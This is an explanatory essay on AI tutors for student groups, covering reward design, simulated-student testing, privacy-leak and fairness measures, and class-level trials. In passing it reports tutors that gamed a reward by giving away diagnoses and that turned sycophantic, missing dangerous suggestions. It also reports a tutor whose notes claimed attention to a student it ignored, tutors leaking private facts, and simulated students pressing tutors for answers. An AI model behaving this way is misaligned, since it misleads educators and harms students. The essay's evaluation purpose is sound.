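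5. Two other models check the draft for medical errors, safety and tone, and the tutor revises it if necessary.
6. The students question the patient or ask a medical expert, also played by a model.

The team trained a fairly small model, with 7 billion parameters, on about 48,000 dialogues from the simulator. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out replies and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A judge model scored each reply from −2 to 2 on several criteria, covering its structure, the quality of the assessments, and medical accuracy and safety. In simplified form:

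> reward = sum of the scores, if no critical score is negative
>
> reward = −15, if any critical score is negative

The critical criteria are correct structure, factual accuracy and safety. With seven criteria, a reply that scores 2 on six of them and −1 on safety has a total of 11 but a reward of −15, so good teaching can't make up for dangerous advice. A school's developer could use the same method to stop a tutor from revealing private information when doing so would make an explanation clearer.

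An earlier reward, based on whether the group reached the correct diagnosis, taught the tutor to give the diagnosis away. Another, based on a friendly tone, made the tutor too agreeable, and it sometimes failed to correct dangerous suggestions.

Another judge model, GPT-4.1, scored each tutor from 1 to 10 on how well it managed several students. A tutor that mostly responds to the most active students gets a 6, and one that mechanically asks each student in turn gets a 7. A tutor must draw in quiet students and make good use of disagreements to get a 10. The table gives the scores on two sets of medical cases.

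| Tutor | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| ClinTutor-R1 | 8.41 | 8.55 |
| GPT-4o | 8.26 | 8.39 |
| o3 | 8.18 | 8.23 |
| ClinTutor-R1 without written reasoning | 8.06 | 7.87 |
| ClinTutor-R1 without reinforcement learning | 7.83 | 7.95 |
| ClinTutor-R1 without the reward for good assessments | 7.45 | 7.62 |
| The model it started from | 7.04 | 7.13 |

When trained without the reward for good assessments, the tutor managed students worse than it did with no reinforcement learning, and worse than a version that wrote no reasoning. So a tutor that writes careless notes about each student may do worse than one that writes none. ClinTutor-R1 also came first at managing students when Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-5 was the judge, but the rival models, GPT-4o and o3, are well behind today's best.

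### From one student to ten

He and colleagues also varied the group size from one student to ten. ClinTutor-R1's base model scored 7.25 for managing four students but only 6.02 for ten. Another medical tutor, Med-SocraticLM, fell from 7.48 to 6.86. ClinTutor-R1 and GPT-4o kept overall averages above 8 at every size. That is a good result for ClinTutor-R1, which was trained on conversations with at most three students, but GPT-4o achieved it without any special training. A school that uses a strong general model may not need a specialised one for group discussions.

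The scores are a little suspicious because ClinTutor-R1 got 8.31 for managing several students when it was teaching only one. The judge was probably rewarding good teaching in general.

The tutor's response time grows roughly in proportion to the number of students, because it writes an assessment of each one. Responses took less than five seconds with up to ten students. At the same rate, a class of 30 could wait about 15 seconds, and a lively chat may have moved on by then. He et al. suggest running the assessments in parallel.

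Three experts in medical education rated 100 dialogues and gave ClinTutor-R1 8.92 for managing students, compared with 8.42 for o3. In a separate study, 200 medical students who tried the tutors online rated ClinTutor-R1 higher than o3 for the quality of teaching, which included individual attention (8.89 against 8.66), and were more willing to recommend it (8.70 against 8.04). But they found o3 more pleasant to interact with (8.55 against 8.25). The students were all adults who used the tutors only briefly, and nobody tested whether they became better at diagnosis.

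### Correcting a mistake in front of the others

He and colleagues tested how well AI tutors correct students by planting errors in 300 simulated cases with four students each. One student in each case had instructions to state a false fact, settle on a diagnosis too early or propose something unsafe. A correction counted as successful if that student admitted and corrected the error in the next turn. ClinTutor-R1 succeeded in 88.5% of cases and GPT-4o in 81.5%.

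Simulated students may concede more easily than real ones. The measure also covers only the student who made the error, so it doesn't show whether the other three had picked up the mistake. Nor can a simulation show whether a real student would be embarrassed into silence for the rest of the lesson.

In one of the paper's examples, three students look at an X-ray of a patient's neck after a car crash, and all miss a slipped vertebra. The original model tells them they haven't looked carefully enough and gives the diagnosis. ClinTutor-R1 first mentions what they got right, then asks what clues in the X-ray might point to an alignment problem. He and colleagues prefer the second response because the students can find the answer themselves.

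The question is kinder, but it names both the vertebra and the condition, so there isn't much left to find. ClinTutor-R1 also praises Robert and David by name but leaves out Jessica, even though it recorded in its notes that she was unsure about the X-ray and needed more practice. A school that read only the notes would conclude that the tutor was looking after her, so schools should read the tutor's messages as well.

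At the table, the tutor can correct Chloe privately and give the group an invented example, so that Ben hears the correction too.

### Drawing in a quiet student

A sample prompt in *LLM Bazaar* has the tutor say it would like to hear from someone who hasn't spoken yet, and then name the student. This gives Ben an opening but also draws everyone's attention to his silence. GUIDE has a better rule, under which the tutor takes a specific point from an active member and asks a quieter one to react to it. For example, it could write, "Amira says the pieces must be the same size. Ben, does your drawing show that?"

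Another of GUIDE's rules could backfire in a class. If one person does most of the thinking and the others just agree briefly, the facilitator is supposed to press the "coasting" members for their reasons. Chloe writes short messages because of her English, and pressing her in public could make her write even less.

There is little evidence that AI makes participation more equal. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* found only limited effects on the balance between members. In *Agentic AI as Undercover Teammates* (2025), some groups of learners had an AI teammate that was either supportive or argumentative. On a scale where 1 means that everyone contributes equally, groups scored 0.87 without an AI, 0.89 with the supportive one and 0.88 with the argumentative one. These differences could easily be due to chance, as could the differences in the number of messages. However, the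 groups were already well balanced, so the AI had little to improve. Both kinds of teammate also differ from a tutor that invites Ben to speak.

Participants in GUIDE's open discussions didn't write more than those with the original facilitator, and the study didn't test learning. Wu and colleagues cite older research in which simpler conversational agents supported group learning effectively. But none of these newer experiments found both more equal participation and more learning, so a school shouldn't assume that one leads to the other.

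Schools could use the design of *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) to compare private and public invitations to speak. The study randomly assigned 138 groups of three to an AI that helped each member privately, an AI that addressed the whole group, or no AI. Each member had different information about job candidates, so a group could make the wrong decision if one member stayed silent. The AI provided summaries as well as encouraging quiet members to speak, so a school that wants to know the effect of the invitations should test them separately. It should also give each student a maths test afterwards.

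### A private assistant beside the group's assistant

*CollaClassroom* (Sayeed, Saiem and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that gives students both kinds of channel on one screen. A personal assistant called My Chatter explains things and gives hints, while a Group Chatter suggests ideas and helps to moderate the discussion. Both use the same study materials. Chloe could ask My Chatter what "denominator" means without stopping the group, then return to the discussion and use the word.

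Twelve Bangladeshi university students tried it in groups of two to four for 30 to 60 minutes. Eight were satisfied and four were neutral, and ten felt no frustration. Students who thought the AI supported equal participation also tended to think it contributed meaningfully to the discussion. The paper gives this correlation as 0.86 in one place and 0.66 in another, for what appear to be the same two questions.

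Either way, it is a correlation between two opinions. Sayeed and colleagues didn't report how much each student wrote, so the study can't show that participation was equal. They also didn't test what anyone had learned. Private help could give the students less reason to explain things to each other.

### The same problem, led in two ways

In the first version of an invented exchange, the tutor posts 1/2 + 1/3 in the group channel and responds to whoever answers first. Amira writes 5/6. The tutor confirms it, explains that both fractions need the same denominator, tells Chloe that she can't add the denominators, and posts the next problem, all in less than a minute. Amira is happy, Dan copies her answer, and Ben puts away a drawing that would have worked. The tutor has corrected Chloe in front of everyone, with an explanation that depends on a word she doesn't know.

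In the second version, the tutor first asks everyone to spend two minutes on the problem in their private channels, much as the students in ClinEdu report privately before the discussion. Amira sends 5/6 and Chloe sends 2/5. Dan asks for the answer, and Ben writes that he has drawn two bars. The tutor then posts a different question for the whole table: "Suppose someone works out 1/2 + 1/2 by adding the top numbers and adding the bottom numbers, and gets 2/4. Can that be right?"

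All four know that two halves make a whole, so all four can answer. Chloe can see what is wrong with her method without the tutor telling anyone that she used it. The tutor suggests privately that Ben draw this sum too, and asks whether he would like to show the others. If he says no, it doesn't ask again in public. Dan gets a hint about cutting both fractions into sixths once he has written a first step. Amira gets a harder question in her private channel, whether adding tops and bottoms can ever give the right answer for two positive fractions. (It can't, because the result always lies between the two fractions, while their sum is bigger than either.)

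While the students respond to each other, the tutor stays silent. If its notes show that someone is lost, it writes to that student privately. Afterwards, everyone tries 1/2 + 1/4 alone. If only Ben still has trouble, the group moves on and the tutor gives him more examples in his private channel. If Chloe has trouble too, the tutor goes back to the idea with the whole group.

The second version might take six or seven minutes, and Amira will finish fewer problems. It is worth the time when the students at the table are learning a new idea or several of them share a mistake. For the tenth problem of the same kind, it would waste everyone's time, including Ben's.

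## Testing the tutor on simulated groups

A tutor that leads one fractions lesson well may still neglect Ben in the next, or mention his file after forty messages. The school can look for such failures before any child uses the tutor. To do this, it runs lessons with simulated students, which are language models instructed or trained to act as learners. The school can run hundreds of these lessons in a few days, and a leak in one of them harms nobody.

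### Building the test groups

Before the first run, the school writes down what the tutor ought to do in each case, so that nobody can adjust the standard to the results. The test then has six steps:

1. Write a profile for each simulated student, covering what they can do, which mistakes they make, how they write and how often they ask for help. Combine the profiles into many groups, including some in which everyone is at the same level.
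2. Plant invented private facts that no model could guess, such as a reading test on 14 March, and list who may hear each one. Some facts should relate to the task, because those surfaced far more often in PiSAs. Have people who are entitled to a fact ask for it too.
3. Script several conflicts for each point of the precedence rule. For example, Dan begs for the answer, Ben pastes in an email from his parent, or a student hints at danger after the teacher has told the tutor to stick to maths. Add cases without a conflict, in which the tutor should simply do what the student asks.
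4. Vary the group from one student to eight and the lesson from ten messages to sixty. The model that ClinTutor-R1 started from managed ten students worse than four, and some models in Muses-Bench leaked more as the rounds went on.
5. Repeat lessons with the names swapped, and again with the speaking order changed, but with exactly the same work.
6. Run every version several times, because a model's replies vary.

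The fifth step is harder than it looks. Once the tutor has replied, the simulated students react to what it wrote, so two lessons that began with the same work drift apart. The school can replay a fixed transcript up to some point and compare only the tutor's next message. Or it can let both lessons run and compare many pairs of them, as Zhao and colleagues did in EduFair-Bench. For each question, they subtracted the tutor's score with one student description from its score with the other. They ranked these differences by size, ignoring the sign, and calculated

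> r = (W⁺ − W⁻) / (W⁺ + W⁻)

where W⁺ is the sum of the ranks for questions on which the first description got better tutoring, and W⁻ is the sum for the rest. Suppose the same work gets better help under Amira's name on three questions, by 1, 3 and 4 points, and better help under Ben's name on a fourth, by 2 points. The ranks are 1, 3 and 4 for Amira and 2 for Ben, so r = (8 − 2) / (8 + 2) = 0.6. Four questions prove nothing, and Zhao and colleagues required at least 15. The school should also compare two runs under the same names to see how large a difference chance produces.

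A swap can introduce a contradiction, such as a student named "Ben" who mentions being a girl. In EduFair-Bench, the gender gap was larger in 11 of 15 combinations of tutor and subject when the tutor's information about the student's gender contradicted the student's instructions.

### Six measures

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Attention against the rule | Add up the differences between each student's actual share and their share under the rule, ignoring the sign, and halve the total |
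| Worst-off student | Take the lowest result in each group, then average over the groups |
| Spread | Subtract the lowest result in each group from the highest, and compare this with the gap before the lesson |
| Leaks per recipient | Count each private fact once for every person who wrongly received it, and divide by the number of such leaks that were possible |
| Usefulness score | Divide the entitled requests that the tutor met by all entitled requests |
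| Precedence | Divide the conflicts that the tutor resolved correctly by all scripted conflicts, separately for each point of the rule |

In the invented lesson log used earlier for the audit, Dan got half of the maths help and Ben only 5%. The differences between the share each student got and the share they should have got add up to 80 percentage points. This total counts misdirected help twice, once for the student who got too much and once for the student who got too little, so 40% of the help went to the wrong student. A group message that reveals one of Ben's facts counts as three leaks, because Amira, Chloe and Dan all read it. Each point of precedence needs its own figure, because a tutor that resolves 95 of 100 conflicts correctly may have failed all five that involved danger.

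Many tests of AI tutors instead report an average score per reply, which can be high even when the tutor neglects a student. In the same log, the tutor answered 30 requests, only one of them from Ben. Suppose a judge gives the reply to Ben 2 points out of 5 and the other 29 replies 4.6 each. The average is still 4.5. Averaging the scores for each student first, and then across students, gives 3.95, which at least reveals a problem. But if the reply to Ben had been perfect, both averages would have been above 4.6, even though he had no help for the rest of the lesson. Neither average accounts for messages the tutor never sent. The profiles therefore have to state when each student needs help, so that the school can count the times the tutor should have written and didn't.

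### Whether the students are realistic

These measures are only as good as the simulated students. In their October 2026 synthesis of tutoring research, Adak and colleagues distinguish three checks: whether simulated students behave like real ones, have the intended ability, and change realistically after teaching. Of the 88 studies they coded, 14 used simulated students.

*Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares models' behaviour with that of real students in about 1,900 online chats between maths tutors and middle school students. The researchers gave each model a chat up to some point and compared its next message with what the student wrote. GPT-4.1, simply told to act like a student, made the same kind of move as the student (such as answering, asking or acknowledging) 50% of the time. The best of the small models the team trained on such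 chats did so 68% of the time. When the real student made a mistake, GPT-4.1 made the same one only 2% of the time, and no trained model exceeded 8%.

That is a severe test, since even the same child might answer differently on another day. But the simulated students' messages were also the wrong length. Real students wrote about four words per message. GPT-4.1 wrote about eleven, even when given a real conversation as an example, and the best trained model wrote about two. All the methods produced students who were too much alike, which is a particular problem for a group test. If Ben and Dan behave almost identically, the school can't find out whether the tutor treats quiet students differently from insistent ones.

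Ability is just as hard to control. In *Developing Authentic Simulated Learners for Mathematics Teacher Learning* (2026), 15 trainee teachers practised on a simulated fifth-grader who had to find a fraction between 2/3 and 7/8. They complained that he was sometimes "talking too much" or "being too smart". *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) calls this the competence paradox, in which a broadly capable model has to act like a student who knows only part of the subject. The model can still add fractions, so its mistakes may be superficial changes to a correct solution.

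Yuan and colleagues require a simulated student to apply a given misconception wherever it is relevant, make the same kind of mistake on equivalent problems and throughout the conversation, and otherwise perform at the intended level. They also propose a five-level label, from E0, where nobody has specified what the student knows, to E4, where data from real learners determine both what the student knows and how that changes. Telling a model to be "a weak maths student" gives a tester very little to check. Chloe's profile should reach at least E3, where stable misconceptions cause the mistakes.

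The school can check this without the tutor. If the simulated Chloe adds the top numbers and the bottom numbers separately, she should answer 2/5 to 1/2 + 1/3 and 3/7 to 1/4 + 2/3. She should still know that 1/2 is more than 1/3. If she gives 11/12 for the second sum, she has used knowledge that the real Chloe doesn't have. The school should repeat the check after a long chat about something else, because *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that simulated novices can drift towards expert behaviour, especially when they rely mainly on a prompt.

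Some simulators now model whole groups. *AgentSchool* (2026) gives each simulated student explicit misconceptions and a map of what they know. Its students differed more in what they mastered and got wrong than those in a simpler simulator, and they also formed cliques and followed opinion leaders. The evidence that this group behaviour is realistic is that it fits theories of classroom life, which is weaker evidence than a comparison with recordings of real groups.

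### Students who learn too easily

A simulated student who understands everything after one hint makes any tutor look good. In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind Muses-Bench, tried to train models that both resemble particular people and respond to teaching. They tested models of 60 real learners: 30 chess players, 15 people learning to write English and 15 maths students. A single learner leaves few records, so the team first trained a small model on many learners' records, then trained a separate copy further on each person's records.

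They scored each model on two things. Fidelity is how well its responses match the real person's. Responsiveness is how often it reaches the correct answer after a tutor has explained a mistake. (In the English tests, this means reproducing the teacher's correction.)

| Subject | Fidelity, GPT-5.4 | Fidelity, StudentSim | Responsiveness, GPT-5.4 | Responsiveness, StudentSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
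| Chess | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| English writing | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Maths | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.92 |

The chess result is impressive, but in maths the trained models chose the same option as the real student, out of four, only 64% of the time. This was only slightly more often than GPT-5.4 did when it was just prompted to play that student.

A high responsiveness score doesn't show that a simulated student learns as the real one would. A simulated Ben who understands every explanation at once would score 1.0, even if the real Ben needs six. In chess and maths, a language model wrote the explanations afterwards, so there is no record of how the real learners would have responded to them. A score of 0.92 may therefore describe a simulated student who is unusually easy to teach. The score also covers only a single explanation and doesn't measure what the student remembers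 a week later.

Yang and colleagues also used a StudentSim model to train a chess tutor. Players judged 90.5% of its replies free of misleading errors, compared with 75.7% before this training and 71.6% when GPT-5.4 simulated the student. But the StudentSim version had two extra scoring programs, one for describing the board correctly and one for teaching style, so the simulated student may not explain all of the improvement. The simulated student was also the general model of chess players, not a model of one person.

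A school can use a control to check whether the simulated students in its own test learn too easily. It gives the same groups a useless tutor that replies politely but explains nothing. If Ben improves as much with this tutor as with the real one, his learning gain can't be used to judge the real tutor.

### Students who guess, get stuck or stop working

Most simulated students are cooperative, unlike Ben, who goes silent, and Dan, who wants the answer. In *Simulating Disengaged Students to Evaluate LLM-based Tutors*, Meng and Lin (2026) simulated five states: engaged, gaming the system (rushing through guesses and hints), wheel-spinning (practising a skill repeatedly without mastering it), off-task and mixed. They defined the states by rules a program can apply to real logs. For example, a wrong answer in under two seconds counts as gaming, and more than ten attempts without three right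 answers in a row counts as wheel-spinning.

Two people independently labelled 100 real sessions. They chose the same label for 84, and the rules gave that label to 68 of those. But of the 21 sessions that the rules classed as gaming, the two people labelled only nine as gaming and seven as wheel-spinning. A tutor that acts on these rules may therefore scold a student who is trying hard and failing.

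There was also a trade-off between realism and control. Meng and Lin trained a small model on real logs, and its response times were closer to real students' than GPT-4o's were. Telling the trained model which state to imitate narrowed the gap between its share of right answers and real students' from 54 percentage points to 20 for gaming and from 51 to 18 for wheel-spinning. But a classifier could identify the intended state in only 30% of its sessions, compared with 76% of GPT-4o's and the 20% expected from guessing. To test how the tutor treats a stuck student, a school needs to check both that the log looks real and that the simulated student is recognisably stuck.

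Five AI tutors then each taught simulated students in each state for 40 sessions, for a total of 1,000 sessions of ten exchanges. GPT-4o-mini scored the tutors on relevance, support for the student's own thinking and success in re-engaging the student. Average scores differed by only 0.01 to 0.03 between kinds of student, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the ranking of the five tutors stayed the same, even with 20 exchanges. Meng and Lin warn that a stable ranking can hide differences between students, but the differences they found are too small to demonstrate this, since they had set 0.10 as the smallest meaningful difference. The tutors may have served every kind of student about equally well, or GPT-4o-mini's scores may have missed differences. Each tutor also taught only one student at a time, so students never had to compete for its help.

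### Longer lessons and students who press for answers

*SAFETUTORS* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models, none of them among today's best, on 3,135 single questions and 2,820 conversations of five to eight turns in maths, physics and chemistry. The study looked for 11 kinds of harm to learning, such as doing the student's thinking or reinforcing a misconception. On average, harm was more common in the conversations than in the single questions, by 6 percentage points in physics and chemistry and 11 in maths.

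The paper's most striking figure, a rise from 17.7% to 77.8%, covers only one of the 11 kinds of harm, a category that includes excessive trust in the AI, dependence on it and emotional attachment. Factual and similar errors fell from 60.5% to 11.9%. Some models changed a great deal in ways that matter for Dan. In physics, for example, GPT-5-mini enabled shortcuts, did students' assignments or caused similar harms in 16% of single replies and 76% of longer conversations.

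In Hazra and colleagues' longer conversations, the student pushed step by step towards a particular harm. Those conversations contained more pressure as well as more turns, so these results don't show that length alone makes tutors worse. A school can separate the effects of length and pressure by running lessons of the same length with a patient Dan and an insistent one.

Simulated students may also be too easy to refuse. Zhao, Knežević and Käser (2026), in *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks*, found that models that were only told to get the answer out of a tutor often did it badly. They therefore trained a model to do it, and report that simple defences made tutors give away fewer answers. Teachers who know how their students argue should also try the tutor themselves.

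### Checking the model that judges

A program can count words per student and search for a planted date. Recognising a poor hint or an implied leak takes judgment, and most test teams use another language model for that. Such judges can agree well with people if the questions are narrow. For EduFair-Bench, three researchers labelled 180 tutor messages without knowing how the tutor's instructions had described the student. The judge's agreement with them ranged from 0.79 to 1.00 across criteria, but only after four workshops on the wording.

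Meng and Lin's judge did less well. Its relevance scores correlated with human ratings at only 0.33, rising to 0.61 when they rewrote the criterion. The overall correlation was 0.82, short of the 0.85 target they had set in advance. The judge also overrated sessions with disengaged students slightly more than the others, which is the worst kind of error for Ben. When a second model judged 200 of the transcripts, its scores correlated with the first judge's at just 0.48, and some tutors in the middle of the ranking changed places.

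Adak and colleagues also warn against using closely related models as both student and judge, because the tutor may then score well by suiting the habits of that model family. SafeTutors has a milder form of this problem. GPT-5.2 filtered the test questions and was also one of the three judges, though deciding by majority vote limits its influence.

A school can check its judge with 200 transcripts that contain equal numbers of quiet, struggling, advanced and insistent students. Two teachers score each transcript without seeing the judge's scores. If the teachers disagree, the criterion is too vague and needs rewriting. If they agree, the school compares their scores with the judge's separately for each kind of student, because good agreement about students like Amira can hide poor agreement about students like Ben. The school should also add 50 leaks to other transcripts, half of them only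 implied, and count how many the judge finds.

### What 300 clean sessions prove

Suppose the tutor leaks nothing in 300 sessions. If the true chance of a leak is p per session and the sessions are independent, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest rate that the test can't rule out at 95% confidence is the one at which this chance is 5%:

> (1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

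So the tutor may still leak in about 1% of sessions, which adds up over a school year. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the leak rate after n sessions without a leak is 3/n, so lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean sessions. Showing that the tutor meets the earlier target of at most one leak in about 1,900 replies would take about 5,700 independent replies without a leak.

Three hundred runs of one group with the same planted facts mostly test one situation, so the facts, the profiles and the course of the lesson have to vary for the runs to be independent. If the judge finds only 70% of the leaks deliberately written into transcripts to test it, the limit rises from 1% to about 1.4%. The result also applies only to lessons like the simulated ones, and real students will think of things that nobody scripted.

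### Results that should stop a launch

The school should set its limits before the test. The ones below are a suggestion, and any one of them is enough to keep the tutor out of the classroom until someone has fixed the problem:

- The tutor misses a clear sign of danger in a scripted case, or alerts the person whom the message describes as the danger, even once.
- A fact from one student's private notes appears in a classmate's channel. The separation between the stores has then failed, however rarely it happens.
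- Any kind of student regularly gets less than half of their share under the rule.
- The worst-off student learns no more than with the useless tutor.
- Swapping names changes the help by clearly more than repeating the lesson under the same names.
- The tutor refuses more than one in ten requests that it should meet.
- The judge and the teachers disagree about struggling students, which makes the judge's scores for those students unusable.

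After the developers repair the tutor, the school needs to test it on new groups with new facts, because the developers may have fixed only the cases they saw. The school should also repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the underlying model.

Passing the test doesn't show that children will learn. Of the 88 studies that Adak and colleagues coded, ten measured learning in real people, and only one of those tested whether the learning lasted or carried over to new material. Scarlatos and colleagues recommend thorough trials with real students before wide use. Simulated students can't show whether Chloe would be embarrassed by a public correction, whether Dan would work out from Ben's screen why his worksheet is shorter, or whether the four students would explain less to each other because the tutor is there. Simulated students also come to every lesson and answer every message, while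 real students may never open the program.

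## Measuring what the tutor does to a whole class

In a real class, students who share a tutor also affect each other. Amira may pass on a good explanation to Ben at break. If Dan fills the group channel, Chloe has to read more before she finds what she needs. All four have the same teacher, and a bad choice of tutor settings by that teacher can hold them all back. Treating them as four independent cases in a trial therefore makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

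### Assigning whole classes at random

The simplest kind of trial, which compares randomly chosen students who get a tool with classmates who don't, works badly for a shared tutor. Suppose Amira and Chloe get the tutor, while Ben and Dan don't. If Amira explains to Ben what the tutor told her, his score rises too, and the tutor looks less useful than it is. If the teacher spends the lesson helping Amira and Chloe log in, Ben and Dan get less help than usual, and the tutor looks more useful than it is. Students at the same table also can't hold a normal discussion in a channel that only half of them can see.

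Assigning whole classes keeps most of these effects within one comparison group. *AI-Integrated Learning Management System for Middle School* (2026), a proposal for a long-term study, recommends it because students may share the AI's help with others who aren't supposed to have it. As an alternative, it suggests a stepped-wedge rollout, in which every school gets the tool but some start later. This suits schools that don't want to deny anyone the tutor.

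Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, randomly assigned the instructors of 55 classes, with 7,200 students in total, to introduce AI tools of their own design either immediately or a term later. Everyone in a class had equal access. Measured against the same instructors' earlier classes, results on supervised exams without AI improved by 0.26 standard deviations more in classes with the tools than in those without. The plausible range is 0.02 to 0.51, so the benefit could be negligible or large. Each instructor built something different, so the trial doesn't show that any particular design works.

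### How much 1,000 students are worth

The range is so wide because classmates' results resemble each other. The within-class correlation, ρ, measures how much. It is 0 if classmates are no more alike than students from different classes, and 1 if everyone in a class gets the same score. For classes of m students,

> effective number of students = total number / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With 25 students per class and a correlation of 0.2 between classmates' outcomes, the number of students is divided by 1 + 24 × 0.2 = 5.8 to get the effective sample size. A trial with 1,000 students therefore provides about as much information as one with 172 independent students.

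Adding students to the same 40 classes hardly helps. With 50 students in each class, the trial would have 2,000 students but only as much information as 185 independent students would give. With 80 classes of 25, the same 2,000 students would give as much information as 345 independent students. However large the classes are, 40 of them can't give more information than 40 / 0.2 = 200 independent students.

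If half the classes get the tutor, the true effect must be at least about 0.43 standard deviations for the original trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it. With 1,000 independent students, 0.18 would be enough. A true effect of 0.26, the size that Li and colleagues found, would probably go undetected. Testing students before the trial can considerably improve the chance of detecting an effect, because earlier scores explain much of the difference between classes.

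The right value of ρ depends on the age group and subject. *Improving the Design of Evaluations that Include Students, Teachers, and Schools* (Mulolli, Hedberg and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which differences between teachers or classes accounted for 5% to 12% of the variation in elementary maths and reading scores. In secondary courses such as biology, the figure was as high as 20%. If ρ were 5%, the 1,000 students would provide as much information as 455 independent students. In the paper's own data from four US states, scores nearly always varied more between teachers in the same school than between schools, so an analysis has to allow for differences between teachers as well as between schools.

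Correlation between classmates' results causes the most trouble in small trials. *Probe Before You Preach* (2026), which plans a trial of an algebra tutor, warns against drawing confident conclusions from six classes just because they contain 186 students. With a correlation of 0.2, those students would provide only as much information as about 27 independent students. A school with four maths classes would have the equivalent of 17, so it should join a trial with other schools instead of running its own.

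### What an average hides

Suppose that in a class of 24, 18 students gain 6 points and 6 lose 2. The mean gain is (18 × 6 − 6 × 2) / 24 = 4 points, the same as in a class where everyone gains 4. But if the six were already the weakest students, a quarter of the class has gone backwards, and they are now another 8 points behind the rest. A school should therefore report five other results beside the mean:

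| Result | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | The average gain of the students who scored lowest before the trial, compared with the lowest quarter in classes without the tutor |
| Share made worse off | A range for the share of students who would have done better without the tutor |
| Gap between groups | How much the difference between two groups' average scores changed, compared with the change in classes without the tutor |
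| Effects on classmates | The results of students who don't have the tutor but whose classmates do, compared with classes where nobody has it |
| Teacher time | Minutes per student that the teacher spends teaching, supervising the tutor and checking its summaries |

The comparison for the lowest quarter is necessary because students who do very badly on one test tend to do better on the next, since some of them just had a bad day.

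To measure effects on classmates, a trial needs a third set of classes, in which a random half of the students get the tutor. If the other half do worse than students in classes without any tutor, they may be getting less of the teacher's time or fewer explanations from classmates. For the group channel, the school can assign students to tables at random. If students who sit with someone like Dan learn less, his messages may be part of the reason.

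The share made worse off is the hardest to measure. A student who lost 2 points with the tutor might have lost 5 without it, and nobody can observe both. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, proves that even a perfect experiment can usually give only a range. If the outcome is passing or failing a test, the limits are:

> smallest possible share harmed = pass rate without the tutor − pass rate with it, or 0 if this is negative
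>
> largest possible share harmed = pass rate without the tutor or failure rate with it, whichever is lower

If 60% of students pass without the tutor and 70% pass with it, the share harmed could be anywhere from 0% to 30%. If it is 30%, then 40% of students pass because of the tutor and 30% fail because of it.

Looking at groups separately narrows the range. Suppose the pass rate rises from 75% to 100% in the stronger half of the students and falls from 45% to 40% in the weaker half. The overall rate still rises from 60% to 70%, but the share harmed must be between 2.5% and 22.5%. The calculation assumes that one student's use of the tutor doesn't affect another's result, so it is more reliable for private channels than for a group channel.

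### When a helpful tool widens the gap

Kizilcec and Lee (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness in Education*, describe three ways in which a tool can help everyone on average and still have different effects on the gap between two groups. In this example with invented scores, the stronger group starts at 70 points and the weaker one at 40:

| Effect on the gap | Stronger group | Weaker group | Gap | Average gain |
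|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing | 70 → 74 | 40 → 50 | 30 → 24 | 7 |
| Constant | 70 → 78 | 40 → 48 | 30 → 30 | 8 |
| Widening | 70 → 82 | 40 → 46 | 30 → 36 | 9 |

They call it equality when the gap stays constant, because both groups benefit by the same amount, and equity when the gap closes. A school that looks only at average gain would choose the third tool, and one that looks only at the gap would choose the first. Even the third tool helps the weaker group. According to Kizilcec and Lee, most studies of educational technology have found widening gaps.

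The same happened in a trial in Sierra Leone, reported in *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) by Google's LearnLM Team and the organisation Fab AI. The trial covered 1,763 students in 48 maths classes at 12 schools. Within each school and grade, it randomly assigned half the classes to use Gemini for half of their maths lessons. Students worked in pairs on one device, with one typing while the other took notes and helped with the thinking. This pairing makes the trial unusually relevant to a shared tutor, but each pair had its own chat, and the trial didn't compare pairs with students working alone.

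Students in the Gemini classes scored 0.258 standard deviations higher than the others, with a plausible range from 0.027 to 0.488. Students who were already strong benefited most. The trial's estimates imply a gain of about 0.45 for a student who started one standard deviation above the average, and only 0.06 for one who started one standard deviation below it. The team suspects that motivation, digital skills and reading ability held the weaker students back. The effect hardly varied with students' reading scores, though, so the data offer little support for reading ability as a cause.

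The effect also differed between grades, which the average doesn't show. Gemini raised scores by about 0.35 in grade 8 but lowered them by 0.08 in grade 7. The grade 7 result comes from only 16 classes, yet its stated margin of error is much smaller than the whole trial's, which is hard to believe. The result justifies another look at grade 7 but doesn't prove that Gemini harmed those students.

A tutor can also choose each student's practice problems, which might help students who don't know what to ask. Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, gave 770 high school students in Taipei the same chatbot for a five-month Python course. The program also chose the difficulty of each practice problem for a random half of the students, by estimating what each one knew, partly from their chats and code edits. The others got a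 fixed sequence from easy to hard. The adaptive sequence raised scores on a final exam without AI by an average of 0.15 standard deviations. This suggests that the tutor should choose suitable problems for Ben rather than wait for him to ask the right question. But the trial tested only practice in private, and an average can't show whether weaker students benefited as much as stronger ones.

In English secondary schools, the effect on the gap between disadvantaged and other students is unclear. Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation*, compared four weeks of science revision on Medly, an AI tutoring platform, with students' usual revision. Medly raised scores by 2.56 marks out of 35, or 0.33 standard deviations. The estimated effects for the two groups were similar, but the plausible range for the difference runs from 2.25 marks in favour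 of one group to 3.39 in favour of the other, so the gap could have closed, stayed the same or widened. Also, 30.7% of the students never took the final test.

A school can't count on closing the gap between high and low achievers just by choosing which existing version of a tool each group gets. *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It* (2026) tested rules for making that choice on data from 30 randomised experiments, in which 82.0% of high achievers completed the work, compared with 63.8% of low achievers. None of the rules detectably narrowed the gap. Each experiment compared only two versions, so the results don't show whether extra help would have worked.

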